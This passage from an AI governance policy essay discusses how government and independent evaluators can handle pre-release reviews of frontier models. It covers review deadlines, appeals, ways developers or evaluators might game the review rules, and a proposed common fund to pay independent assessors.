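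A government that can block dangerous models also needs a rule for models it can't assess in time. Automatic approval would reward developers for delaying the review, but automatic refusal could keep a useful product off the market indefinitely because reviewers are short-staffed. When the model runs on the developer's servers, a reasonable compromise is to extend the review once and then allow a restricted release. For downloadable weights, refusing release until the review is complete is easier to defend because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

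If a government restricts a model, the developer needs a way to contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends a written explanation of the evidence and the standard, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. Where no government has this power and a review is inconclusive, a named executive should sign any decision to release the model and report that decision to the board.

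### Can either side game these rules?

A developer could avoid a longer review by splitting a large improvement into small updates. Suppose the review is extended to 20 days when a score rises by more than five points. If evaluators compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates of two points each would raise the score by 20 points without triggering the longer review. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed model would trigger it at the third update, when the total rise reaches six points.

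OpenAI's plan calls for clear thresholds for reviewing later versions but does not set them. The thresholds should also cover new tools and looser safeguards, which can make a product more dangerous without changing its benchmark scores. Evaluators should keep some tests private so that a developer can't train its model to stay just below a threshold. A full review every six months would also check for changes that the tests did not measure.

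An evaluator could drag out a review because it is overcommitted, earns a daily fee or wants to avoid a difficult judgement. A fixed fee removes the financial incentive. A list of permitted pauses and a deadline for preliminary findings, perhaps on day 10, would make unexplained delays visible. If the evaluator misses that deadline without a good reason, the developer should be able to bring in a replacement without being accused of looking for a friendlier one.

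Someone other than the developer could choose the replacement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors, rotate them and protect those who report interference. Each large company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10 million to $50 million. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 audits at AAL-1. The fund could stop assigning work to evaluators who were repeatedly late, though it would have few others to choose from until the field grew.

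A developer can also reduce the time left for review by spending the first week on security forms or holding back most of its documents until the last few days. The forms don't shorten the review if the review period starts only once the evaluator has working access, and standing contracts can deal with most of them before a model is ready. If documents arrive after the agreed date, the evaluator could treat them as unexamined, or extend the review if they affect its conclusions.

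The developer could also send repeated rounds of comments on the draft report. Limiting the developer to one round of factual corrections, due within three days, would still let it fix errors. It can put any other comments in a published response.
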